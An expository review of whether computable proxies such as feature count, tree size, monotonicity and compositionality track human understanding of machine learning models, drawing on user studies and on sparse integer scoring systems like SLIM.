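# Sparsity, Size, Monotonicity and Compositionality as Proxies for Interpretability

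## What functionally-grounded proxies are and why simplicity is assumed to help

A machine learning model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Doctors, judges and banks have reason to want this from the models they use, since a model can score well on test data and still rely on a pattern that will fail in practice. Finding out whether people understand a model takes participants, time and often the approval of an ethics board. Many researchers skip that step and report something a computer can check, such as how many features a model uses, how many nodes a decision tree has, whether the output always rises with a certain input, or whether an explanation consists of named parts. These measures are proxies for human understanding. They are easy to compute, and anyone who repeats the computation gets the same result, but whether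 they track what people can do with the model has to be tested empirically.

Inspecting a model alone cannot settle whether it is interpretable, because interpretability also depends on the reader and the purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human. A tree of blood-test thresholds that a haematologist understands immediately may mean nothing to a loan officer. Accuracy is easier to measure, because a researcher can compare the model's answers with the labels on held-out examples. No such labels exist for understanding, and *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* attributes the difficulty of evaluation in the field to this lack of ground truth. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) treats interpretability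 as specific to each domain and concludes that it cannot have an all-purpose definition. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, suspect that the notion may be inherently ambiguous, in which case a precise general definition might not be possible.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in response to two habits among researchers. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must somehow be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, and then built better algorithms for that class. Both groups relied on a feeling that they knew interpretability when they saw it. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't dismiss this feeling, since humans are the right test subjects, but they object that it doesn't settle whether all models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable,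 or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples).

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the researcher checks whether the diagnoses improve. The paper recommends a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can stand in for specialists and the experimenter can control things like time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the model on a formal definition of interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

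Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once someone has validated the model class or regularizer in experiments with people. (A regularizer is a penalty that training adds to the prediction error, such as one that grows with the number of features the model uses.) They give two examples of legitimate experiments: improving the accuracy of a model class already known to be interpretable, and showing that a new method yields sparser models than competing methods. In both cases, they assume someone has already run the experiments with people. They make exceptions for methods too immature to test on people and for cases where such tests may be unethical.

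The condition is less strict than it looks, because Doshi-Velez and Kim do not say how far a validation generalizes. For example, they do not say whether an experiment in which students understood trees of depth three would support a claim about nurses reading trees of depth six. That must depend on how similar the readers and tasks are.

They do say that a researcher's claim should match the type of evaluation. Someone who claims to find smaller trees than an earlier algorithm only needs to count nodes. Claiming that the smaller trees help doctors requires testing them with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

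Validation also has to say which properties to validate. The most direct way to find out, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal, would be an enormous table with a row for each real-world task, a column for each method, and in each cell how well people performed that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the table could then reveal hidden factors that make some explanations work better than others. Each cell would need an expensive experiment, so they offer guesses about the factors in the meantime. Their guesses about explanations are:

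- The form of the cognitive chunks, which is their term for the basic units of an explanation. These may be raw features, prototypes, or derived features that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases.
- The number of cognitive chunks. A prototype can hold far more information than a feature, so people may not be able to handle the two in similar quantities.
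- The level of compositionality, meaning whether rules, hierarchies or newly defined units limit how much a reader must process at one time.
- Monotonicity and other interactions between chunks. Does it matter whether chunks combine linearly, or monotonically?
- Uncertainty and stochasticity: how well people understand measures of uncertainty, and randomness in general.

Doshi-Velez and Kim label these as hypotheses, phrase most of them as questions, and report no experiments on them. They also list task properties that might change the answers, including the time available and the reader's expertise. They conjecture that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, which conflicts with the assumption that smaller models are more interpretable.

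### How the proxies are computed

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b. The usual measure of its sparsity is L0, the number of weights that differ from zero:

‖w‖₀ = the number of j for which wⱼ ≠ 0

A linear model with weights (3, 0, −0.5, 0, 0) has an L0 of 2, the number of nonzero weights. A reader can ignore the other three inputs because a zero weight removes a feature from the model. In neural networks, researchers count either nonzero weights or nonzero internal activations, so "sparse" is ambiguous unless they specify which.

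L0 is awkward to optimise. With p features there are 2ᵖ possible subsets to choose from, and a count jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no slope for a training procedure to follow. The standard way round the problem is to replace the count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights:

‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|

Lasso regression picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus λ‖w‖₁, where the researcher chooses λ. The absolute value has the same slope all the way down to zero, so a feature's weight ends at exactly zero if using the feature would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty. A squared penalty flattens out near zero and tends to leave many tiny weights. L1 is a relaxation of L0, and the two can rank models in opposite order. Five weights of 0.1 have an L1 of 0.5 and an L0 of 5, while the weights in the earlier example have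 an L1 of 3.5 and an L0 of 2. It is useful to train a sparse model with L1 and then report its sparsity with L0.

For decision trees there are three common counts. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, the splits, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Node count is the number of splits and leaves together; a tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, hence 2L − 1 nodes. Depth is the number of splits on the longest route from the root to a leaf. Mean path length is the average number of splits that an input passes through:

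mean path length = Σ pₗ dₗ, summed over all leaves l

Here pₗ is the share of inputs that end in leaf l and dₗ is the number of splits on the path to it. The counts measure different things. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 127 nodes, a depth of 6 and a mean path length of 6. If the 64 leaves are instead arranged along a single chain, with each split sending half of the remaining inputs straight to a leaf, the tree still has 127 nodes, but its depth is 63 and its mean path length is almost exactly 2. The chain is easier for someone who wants the prediction for one typical case, but probably worse for someone who must check every route.

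Monotonicity concerns the direction of an effect. A model is monotonically increasing in input j if raising xⱼ, while every other input stays fixed, never lowers the output:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and x and x′ agree on all other inputs

For a smooth model, this means ∂f/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 everywhere, and for a linear model, it means wⱼ ≥ 0. In the decreasing case, the inequalities are reversed. Unlike the counts, monotonicity is a yes-or-no property, but a programmer can turn it into a number by drawing many inputs, raising xⱼ in each, and recording how often the output falls. Sampling can find violations but can't prove there are none, so some methods build the constraint into the model.

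Compositionality has no agreed formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it in words: part of an explanation defines a new unit as a function of raw units, and the rest uses that unit. This is hard to score because a new unit can either shorten or lengthen an explanation. Suppose the same three conditions (high blood pressure, high blood sugar, a large waist) occur together in four rules. Writing them out each time takes twelve conditions. Defining them once as "metabolic risk" takes three, and using the term in four rules takes one each, for a total of seven. But if only one rule uses the term, the definition lengthens the explanation from three conditions to four. One could count the named concepts, how often each recurs, or the length that naming saves, but none of these would measure whether the reader already knows what metabolic risk is.

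### Why simplicity ought to help

The most common argument for simplicity appeals to the limits of human memory. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* calls sparsity a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, on the grounds that humans can handle at most 7±2 cognitive entities at once. The figure comes from the psychologist George Miller, whose own account gives less direct support for using sparsity than this argument implies.

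Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, argued that immediate memory severely limits how much information people can receive, process and remember. He concluded that it holds a roughly constant number of chunks, more or less regardless of how much information each chunk contains. If it held a fixed number of bits instead, people who can repeat seven decimal digits (about 23 bits) could repeat only two or three random English words, at about 10 bits each. In an experiment by Hayes that Miller reports, people could repeat about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words, a much smaller drop than a fixed number of bits would produce.

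People can therefore hold more by making the chunks bigger. Miller calls this recoding, which means grouping some items, naming the group and remembering the name. Sidney Smith tested the idea with twenty people, who could repeat about nine binary digits or seven octal digits (0 to 7). He taught them schemes for renaming groups of binary digits, such as 101 as 5. After five or ten minutes of study, their span for binary digits rose under every scheme, though by less than expected from their octal span. Smith then drilled himself on the schemes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller attributed the volunteers' smaller gain to lack of practice, since the translation must be almost automatic or the listener loses the next group.

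Miller's memory limit gives a reason to expect that explanations with fewer chunks are easier to understand, and that compositional explanations help, since a named concept is a recoding. But a feature is not necessarily a chunk. An expert may see one familiar pattern in ten lab values that a novice sees as ten numbers, and Miller admitted that he was not very definite about what counts as a chunk. Smith's results also suggest that a new concept helps only after the reader has learned it well. Hayes's participants heard items read aloud, one per second, whereas the reader of a printed tree can look back at it. The memory limit should therefore matter mainly when the reader has to keep something in mind, such as a running total. Miller also suspected that the recurrence of seven across different experiments was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

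Another argument for simplicity is based on people's preferences. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) ran four experiments on how people judge competing explanations, measuring simplicity by the number of causes an explanation invokes. All else being equal, people preferred simpler explanations and more probable ones. When they lacked clear information about probability, they assigned the simpler explanation a higher prior probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) give the example that if diseases are rare, one disease is generally a more likely cause of a patient's symptoms than two.

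People do prefer simpler explanations, but the preference depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults who each read one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, modest when two jointly sufficient causes explained a single effect, and reversed under another arrangement of causes. It is also not obvious what simplicity is. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists several formal definitions from statistics and computer science, from the number of parameters in a model to the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

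Even a reliable preference for simpler explanations would be weak support for a proxy, because these experiments measure which explanation people find better or more likely to be true, not which model they can use. If people treat simplicity as a sign of truth, they may trust a short rule list more than its accuracy justifies, and a researcher who measured only preference would count this as a success.

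The argument closest to machine learning concerns whether a person can compute a model's prediction by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model may be transparent. Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, for instance when there is a proof that it converges to a unique solution.

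Simulatability ties size to understanding almost by definition, because every extra term is another calculation to work through. This fits the common claim that lasso models are more interpretable than dense linear models on the same inputs. Trees need more than one measure of size because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

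He concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective. But because human cognition is limited, he thinks this ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude, which is enough to support his main conclusion that no class of model is interpretable in itself. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, which may each be simple but too numerous for a person to work out the model's decision mentally. On this view, any argument that a decision tree is interpretable has to rest on the size of the particular tree rather than on the type of model.

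### From a smaller model to a better decision

Arguing that improving a proxy brings a practical benefit requires two inferences, which papers often don't separate. Suppose a researcher shrinks a tree from 127 nodes to 31. The first inference is that people can now simulate the tree (work out its output) more quickly or more accurately. The second is that people who can do this will make better diagnoses or catch more bad loans. Counting nodes shows only that the tree is smaller. A human-grounded experiment can test the first inference, and for linear models there is experimental evidence that fewer features make simulation easier. Only an application-grounded experiment can test the second.

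A smaller model is not always easier to understand. Lipton points out that decomposability requires inputs that are themselves understandable, so a sparse model with three heavily engineered features may still be baffling. Dropping features can also change what the remaining weights appear to mean. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A shorter model has fewer weights to read, but it may mislead readers about how a feature relates to the outcome.

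Good simulation can also fail to help, since a person who reproduces a model's output perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer died as a result. If hospitals had used the model for triage, those patients would have lost that treatment. A nurse could compute the risk score correctly and still send the wrong patient home. She would need some medical knowledge to notice that asthma should not lower the risk.

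The inferences a study can support thus depend on which human outcome it measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to alter the prediction (counterfactual simulation). They also suggest having people try to identify errors in a real application. Even forward simulation has no set protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, while its own survey recorded the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula. Four outcomes recur in experiments on proxies.

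| Outcome | What participants do | What the researcher records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Answer a question about the model | Seconds until the answer | A fast answer may be wrong |
| Simulation accuracy | Predict the model's output, or find a change that would alter it | Share of correct answers, or distance from the true output | Ignores whether the model itself is right |
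| Error detection | Decide when to distrust or overrule the model | Share of the model's mistakes that people catch | Depends heavily on knowledge of the subject |
| Preference | Choose between explanations, or rate them | Share of choices, or average rating | People may like what they do not understand |

### A recent benchmark without human readers

Nine years after Doshi-Velez and Kim stated their condition, researchers still use the proxies without testing people. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen methods on 216 real-world datasets, with more than 14,000 model evaluations, but had no participants read the models. They describe the study as the most extensive comparison of intrinsically interpretable models so far, to their knowledge. They counted non-zero weights for linear models, treating anything below 10⁻⁶ in absolute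 value as zero, and nodes for trees. They capped ordinary decision trees at depth 6 because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes and become hard to interpret.

Much of this work is careful. Billa and colleagues compare sizes only within a family, trees with trees and linear models with linear models, because they see no objective way to compare a tree with a formula. They observe that polynomial regression is harder to read than its number of terms suggests, because each term may be a power or a product of several inputs. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's vocabulary, the form of the chunks has changed as well as their number. Billa and colleagues also state that they "did not attempt to quantify interpretability itself", because there is no accepted measure.

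The difficulty is in inferring that a smaller model is easier to understand. GOSDT, one of the tree methods, searches for provably optimal sparse trees, and it produced significantly smaller trees than the standard greedy algorithm at comparable accuracy. Billa and colleagues call these trees "more compact and therefore more easily interpretable". The node counts show that the trees are more compact, but showing that they are easier to interpret would take evidence from readers, which the benchmark does not contain. The claim may well be true for these trees, since a tree of depth 6 can have up to 127 nodes, which is a lot to take in. GOSDT also took roughly a hundred times as long to train as ordinary trees, and the abstract calls the extra training time of sparsity-seeking methods an "interpretability tax". Since a claim should match its evaluation, and the benchmark measured size, "sparsity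 tax" would be more accurate.

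## Size of decision trees and rule sets

The node counts in Billa and colleagues' benchmark belong to the oldest family of proxies, which treat smaller models as more interpretable. For trees, researchers count nodes or leaves. A rule set consists of if-then statements such as "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", and its size is either the number of rules or the number of conditions they contain. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites a rule learner from 2013 whose designers tried to maximise comprehensibility by minimising both numbers.

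The case for small models is partly common sense. A short tree is quicker to read than a long one, and a reader can check all of it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) write in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that it is hard to imagine anyone considering a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with 5. Simple rules also tend to cover more examples, which makes estimates of their accuracy more reliable.

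Small models also help to avoid overfitting. If the training data contain no contradictions, an algorithm can fit them perfectly with one very specific rule for each example, but those rules will be useless for new cases. Most rule learners therefore have a strong bias towards simple models. A researcher who cares only about accuracy will often end up with a small model, and may be tempted to call it interpretable as well. In 2000, Pazzani complained that no study had yet shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters.

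Which of two rule sets is simpler can also depend on whether we count rules or conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues print two lists of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from the same data with different search heuristics. Each list covers all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. One has eleven rules with 13 conditions in total, and most of its rules use a single property, such as a foul odour. The other has seven rules with 35 conditions in total, and its first rule requires a white veil, close gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring.

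### What slows readers down

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to test whether smaller models are easier to use. The participants were business students with no experience of decision tables, trees or rules. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With more complex models, they answered more slowly, made more mistakes and felt less confident. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that a model stops being practical beyond some level of complexity.

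The students did best with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry, so format mattered as well as size. The relation between complexity and performance was also weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether the students knew anything about the subject of the models, so a lack of this knowledge may have contributed to the result.

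Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tried to find out which properties of a tree make it hard to understand. They wrote a survey of 98 questions about trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and fish. They chose animals because everyone knows enough about them to follow the trees. The respondents were data-mining researchers in Slovenia and computing staff and students in Croatia. Sixty-nine completed the first task and 52 completed the whole survey.

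The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Respondents first classified an animal, then said which of its properties would have to change to put it in a different class, checked statements about animals against a tree, and looked for unusual members of a class, such as birds that don't fly. Each respondent worked with trees of several shapes, so Piltaver and colleagues could compare each person's answers across trees.

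Question depth, a property that earlier studies had overlooked, slowed people down most. Piltaver and colleagues define it as the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer the question. If an animal ends up in a leaf two splits below the root, classifying it has a question depth of 2, however many leaves the rest of the tree has. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18.

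Extra leaves also slowed respondents down, but only on non-trivial questions. They mattered more when respondents were looking for unusual animals, which required scanning most of the tree. This fits Lipton's distinction between simulating a whole model and simulating a single prediction.

The evidence that size causes mistakes is weaker. Respondents classified 97.6% of the animals correctly, and neither depth nor size visibly affected this. In the harder tasks, deeper questions lowered accuracy, but not by a statistically significant amount. Experience seems to have mattered more. When looking for unusual animals, data-mining experts answered correctly 89% of the time and students 64%. A "not" in a statement also caused more trouble than greater depth, more leaves or more branches per split.

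Respondents also rated how comprehensible 11 whole trees were. The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches per split. The number of leaves determines the number of nodes in a binary tree, but a tree with three branches per split needs fewer nodes for the same number of leaves (13 instead of 17 for nine leaves). When respondents compared a nine-leaf tree of each kind, those with a clear preference divided evenly between the two, so the four extra nodes apparently made no difference on average.

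The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from 11 averages, which hide considerable disagreement between individuals. The trees were also easy, since no average rating reached "difficult to comprehend". Piltaver and colleagues advise caution about larger trees, and Billa and colleagues allowed trees of up to 127 nodes, far outside the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested.

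If depth matters this much, a good measure of size should take account of where the leaves are. Piltaver and colleagues propose a sum of the leaf depths dₗ, with weights wₗ that the researcher chooses:

c = Σ wₗ dₗ, summed over all leaves l

If wₗ is the share of cases that end in the leaf, c is the mean path length, which some researchers also penalise during training. If wₗ instead reflects the importance of a class, c is lower for trees that reach the important classes in few steps. For example, a hospital could give high weight to leaves for emergencies. With all weights set to 1, c had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, lower than that of the number of leaves. This is unsurprising because respondents were rating the whole tree and had no particular question to answer.

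### Readers who wanted longer models

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets learned from two small data sets, one about labour and one about contact lenses. Later papers disagree on whether there were 50 students or 100. The students considered the smaller models more understandable for contact lenses, but the larger ones more understandable for labour. Allahyari and Lavesson attribute this difference to prior knowledge, because they expected the students to know something about labour but little about contact lenses. Someone who knows the subject can use the extra steps and attributes, which only add reading for someone who doesn't.

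This explanation is plausible, but two data sets cannot establish it, because they will differ in more than familiarity. The study has also been cited for opposite conclusions, because each holds for one of the data sets. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that complexity reduces understandability, while Fürnkranz and colleagues list it under the heading that larger models are more interpretable.

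Doctors have also objected to short models. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree algorithm as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, that showed each attribute's weight and whether it counted for or against the diagnosis. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar case from Lavrač (1999), in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Lage and colleagues take this as a sign that proxies such as depth do not fully capture what makes a model interpretable in every context.

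One explanation for why a busy doctor might want longer rules starts from Michalski's 1983 distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules. A discriminative rule contains just enough to tell one class from the others. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is an excellent discriminative rule, but someone who had never seen an elephant would not learn from it that elephants are large, grey and heavy. A characteristic rule lists everything that members of the class have in common. Tree algorithms search for discriminative rules, so once one test has separated the classes, a second test that agrees with it is redundant. But a doctor may find the second test useful as confirmation, and a diagnosis based on a single lab value may look careless.

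Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) kept each rule short and listed "supporting factors" beside it. These are attributes the rule does not use but whose values differ strongly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors added.

Freitas (2014), who reviewed five types of model including trees, argued against using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. A tree that consists of a single leaf and always predicts the most common class is as small as possible by any count, and anyone can apply it, but it explains nothing about a particular patient. Brevity can also make instructions harder to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow Munroe's example of route directions that tell a driver to take every left except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. These directions are short because they leave the driver to work out which turns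 to skip.

### Crowdsourced judgments of plausibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different things, so Fürnkranz and colleagues define three properties. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more *plausible* if users are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but people who know about weather wouldn't believe it.

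To see how a rule's length affects its plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed paid online workers 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The longer and shorter rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of examples. The rules concerned traffic accidents by country, quality of living in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. The researchers chose subjects that lay people could understand but not judge reliably, so that workers had to rely on common sense. Workers answered on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other.

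The table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive value means workers tended to prefer the longer rule. An asterisk marks values that differ significantly from zero.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ | τ after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20* | −0.03 |
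| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37* | 0.28* |

Workers did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and in two of them they preferred longer ones. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from 250 judgments of only ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated each judgment as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If workers disliked a few of the short rules for some other reason, such as having to rely on a mushroom's smell, the correlation with length could be due to those pairs.

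Fürnkranz and colleagues first consider the conjunction fallacy as an explanation. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The longer description can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description resembles Linda more. An extra condition might similarly make a rule seem more plausible if it fits the reader's picture of a pleasant city or a poisonous mushroom.

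Some readers may also misunderstand "and" in a rule. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't all have to be both. A reader who interprets a rule this way will think that each added condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when it makes the rule narrower.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this by giving a second group of workers the same rule pairs, along with test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not both be true. Workers had to recognise that such a rule was the worse one. In this group, the preference for longer rules disappeared for the quality of living rules but persisted for the mushroom rules, as the last column of the table shows.

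The new questions also excluded more workers, as the share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The second group may therefore have been more careful or better at logic in general, so misreading "and" may only partly explain why the preference disappeared.

A third experiment examined how people weigh evidence, using two numbers that rule learners commonly report. It showed workers each rule's support, the number of examples that match its conditions, and its confidence, the share of those examples for which its prediction is correct. In one pair, the shorter rule matched 995 films and was right about 518 of them (52%), while the longer rule matched 55 films and was right about 29 (53%). The one-point difference is not meaningful, because chance alone can easily shift a percentage from a sample of 55 by six or seven points.

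When workers saw the confidence and support of the film rules, their preferences correlated with confidence (τ = 0.24) but not with support (τ = −0.08). Without these numbers, their preferences did not correlate with confidence. Each added condition makes a rule cover fewer examples and can make it fit them better, so longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support. Someone who looks only at confidence will tend to favour longer rules, including those that fit a handful of examples by luck.

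### Whether preference shows understanding

The experiments on use and acceptance measure different outcomes, so their results are compatible. Smaller trees are faster to use and, at least for the novices in Huysmans and colleagues' study, lead to fewer mistakes. Longer rules and trees can be more acceptable, especially to people who know the subject. The workers who judged plausibility never had to apply a rule to a new case. The respondents who worked through trees about animals rated how comprehensible the trees were, not whether they would accept them as explanations.

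Fürnkranz and colleagues regard comprehension as a prerequisite for plausibility, meaning that a user has to understand a model before judging whether to accept it. But their second experiment suggests that people can judge rules they have not understood. Some workers may have preferred longer rules about cities because they misread "and". A researcher who had collected only the first set of judgments could have concluded that longer rules are easier to understand.

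Preferences are better evidence when people have used the model first. Piltaver and colleagues put the rating tasks at the end of their survey so that novices would have some experience by then. They also asked people to rate the difficulty of each question, and these ratings correlated strongly with the time people needed. Knowledge of the subject also helps. A doctor who rejects a tree as too short may have noticed that it leaves out an important symptom. That would be a reason to doubt the model, and people want interpretable models in large part to find such reasons. The online workers lacked such knowledge by design, so their preferences can't confirm or refute the doctors'.

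Acceptance still matters in practice, because a hospital gains nothing from a model that its doctors refuse to use. But doctors can also accept a model too readily. Lage and colleagues, in their 2019 survey of earlier work, describe a study by Bussone and colleagues (2015) of software that supports clinical decisions. Overly detailed explanations made users trust the system more but also rely on it too much, while short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. A tree that doctors accept more readily because it is longer could therefore lead to worse decisions if they stop questioning it. The same concern applies to supporting factors. A proper test would give doctors some wrong rules and check whether the extra factors help them notice the errors or only make them more willing to agree.

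## Number of input features in a linear model

The size of a linear model is the number of inputs it uses, called its L0. Some very small linear models come from medicine. CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives 1 point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 4. A doctor can add this up without a computer and see which conditions produced the total.

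### How to build a short scoring system

Ustun and Rudin (2015) report in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* that the designers of most widely used scoring systems did not optimise them for accuracy. A panel of physicians simply agreed on the points in CHADS₂, for example. The designers of SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, started from data by fitting a logistic regression, but they then multiplied its weights by 10 and rounded them to the nearest whole number.

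Lasso regression removes features automatically through its L1 penalty. But Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, point out that it doesn't produce whole-number weights, so someone has to round them afterwards. If the weights are 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, rounding gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes three features that together counted for almost as much as the first. Multiplying by 10 before rounding keeps the proportions, but then the doctor has to add up 14s and 4s. Lasso can also pick the wrong features, because the L1 penalty is only guaranteed to find the best sparse model under conditions that rarely hold in practice, and the model it finds may be much less accurate.

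Ustun and Rudin's method, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), searches for whole-number weights directly. Each training example has features xᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·xᵢ. SLIM picks the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≤ 0] + C₀‖w‖₀ + ε‖w‖₁

where each weight must be a whole number in a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. The first term is the share of the N training examples that the model gets wrong. The second charges a price C₀ for every feature. If C₀ is 0.01, SLIM will give up at most one percentage point of training accuracy to remove a feature. The price also caps the size of the model. A model with no features costs at most 1, because it can't get more than 100% of the examples wrong, so the best model never has more than 1/C₀ features.

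The last term only breaks ties. The scores x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ give identical predictions with the same number of features, and a tiny ε makes SLIM choose the smaller weights. This ε is too small to reduce accuracy or add features.

A solver for integer programs (optimisation problems with whole-number unknowns) then finds the weights, often within minutes in Ustun and Rudin's experiments. Because the solver counts errors and features directly, a hospital can set hard limits, such as allowing at most ten features, capping the false alarm rate, or including high blood pressure in the score only if stroke is also included. A researcher using lasso would have to try many penalty settings and hope that one met the limits.

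A small set of permitted weights has a statistical benefit as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|L| − ln δ) / 2N)

where |L| is the number of weight combinations allowed. With ten features and a constant, each taking one of 21 values, |L| is 21¹¹. For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, the error on new patients exceeds the training error by at most 4.3 percentage points. With 1,000 patients, the margin grows to 13.5 points. This guarantee has nothing to do with readers, and would hold just as well if nobody understood what the features meant.

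### Rudin's case for models that people can check

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on both SLIM papers, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should design inherently interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a black box as a predictive model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a human to understand. It recommends that anyone working on high-stakes decisions aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never attempt one.

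A cardiologist can read all five entries of CHADS₂, a short scoring system, object to any of them, and know that nothing else affects the score. By contrast, an explanation of a black box may cover only one patient's prediction and may only approximate the model.

Rudin's argument is much stronger if this advantage comes with little loss of accuracy. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared how well black boxes, linear models and decision trees predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. On both problems, the best black box was right in 89% of cases and the best interpretable model in 88%.

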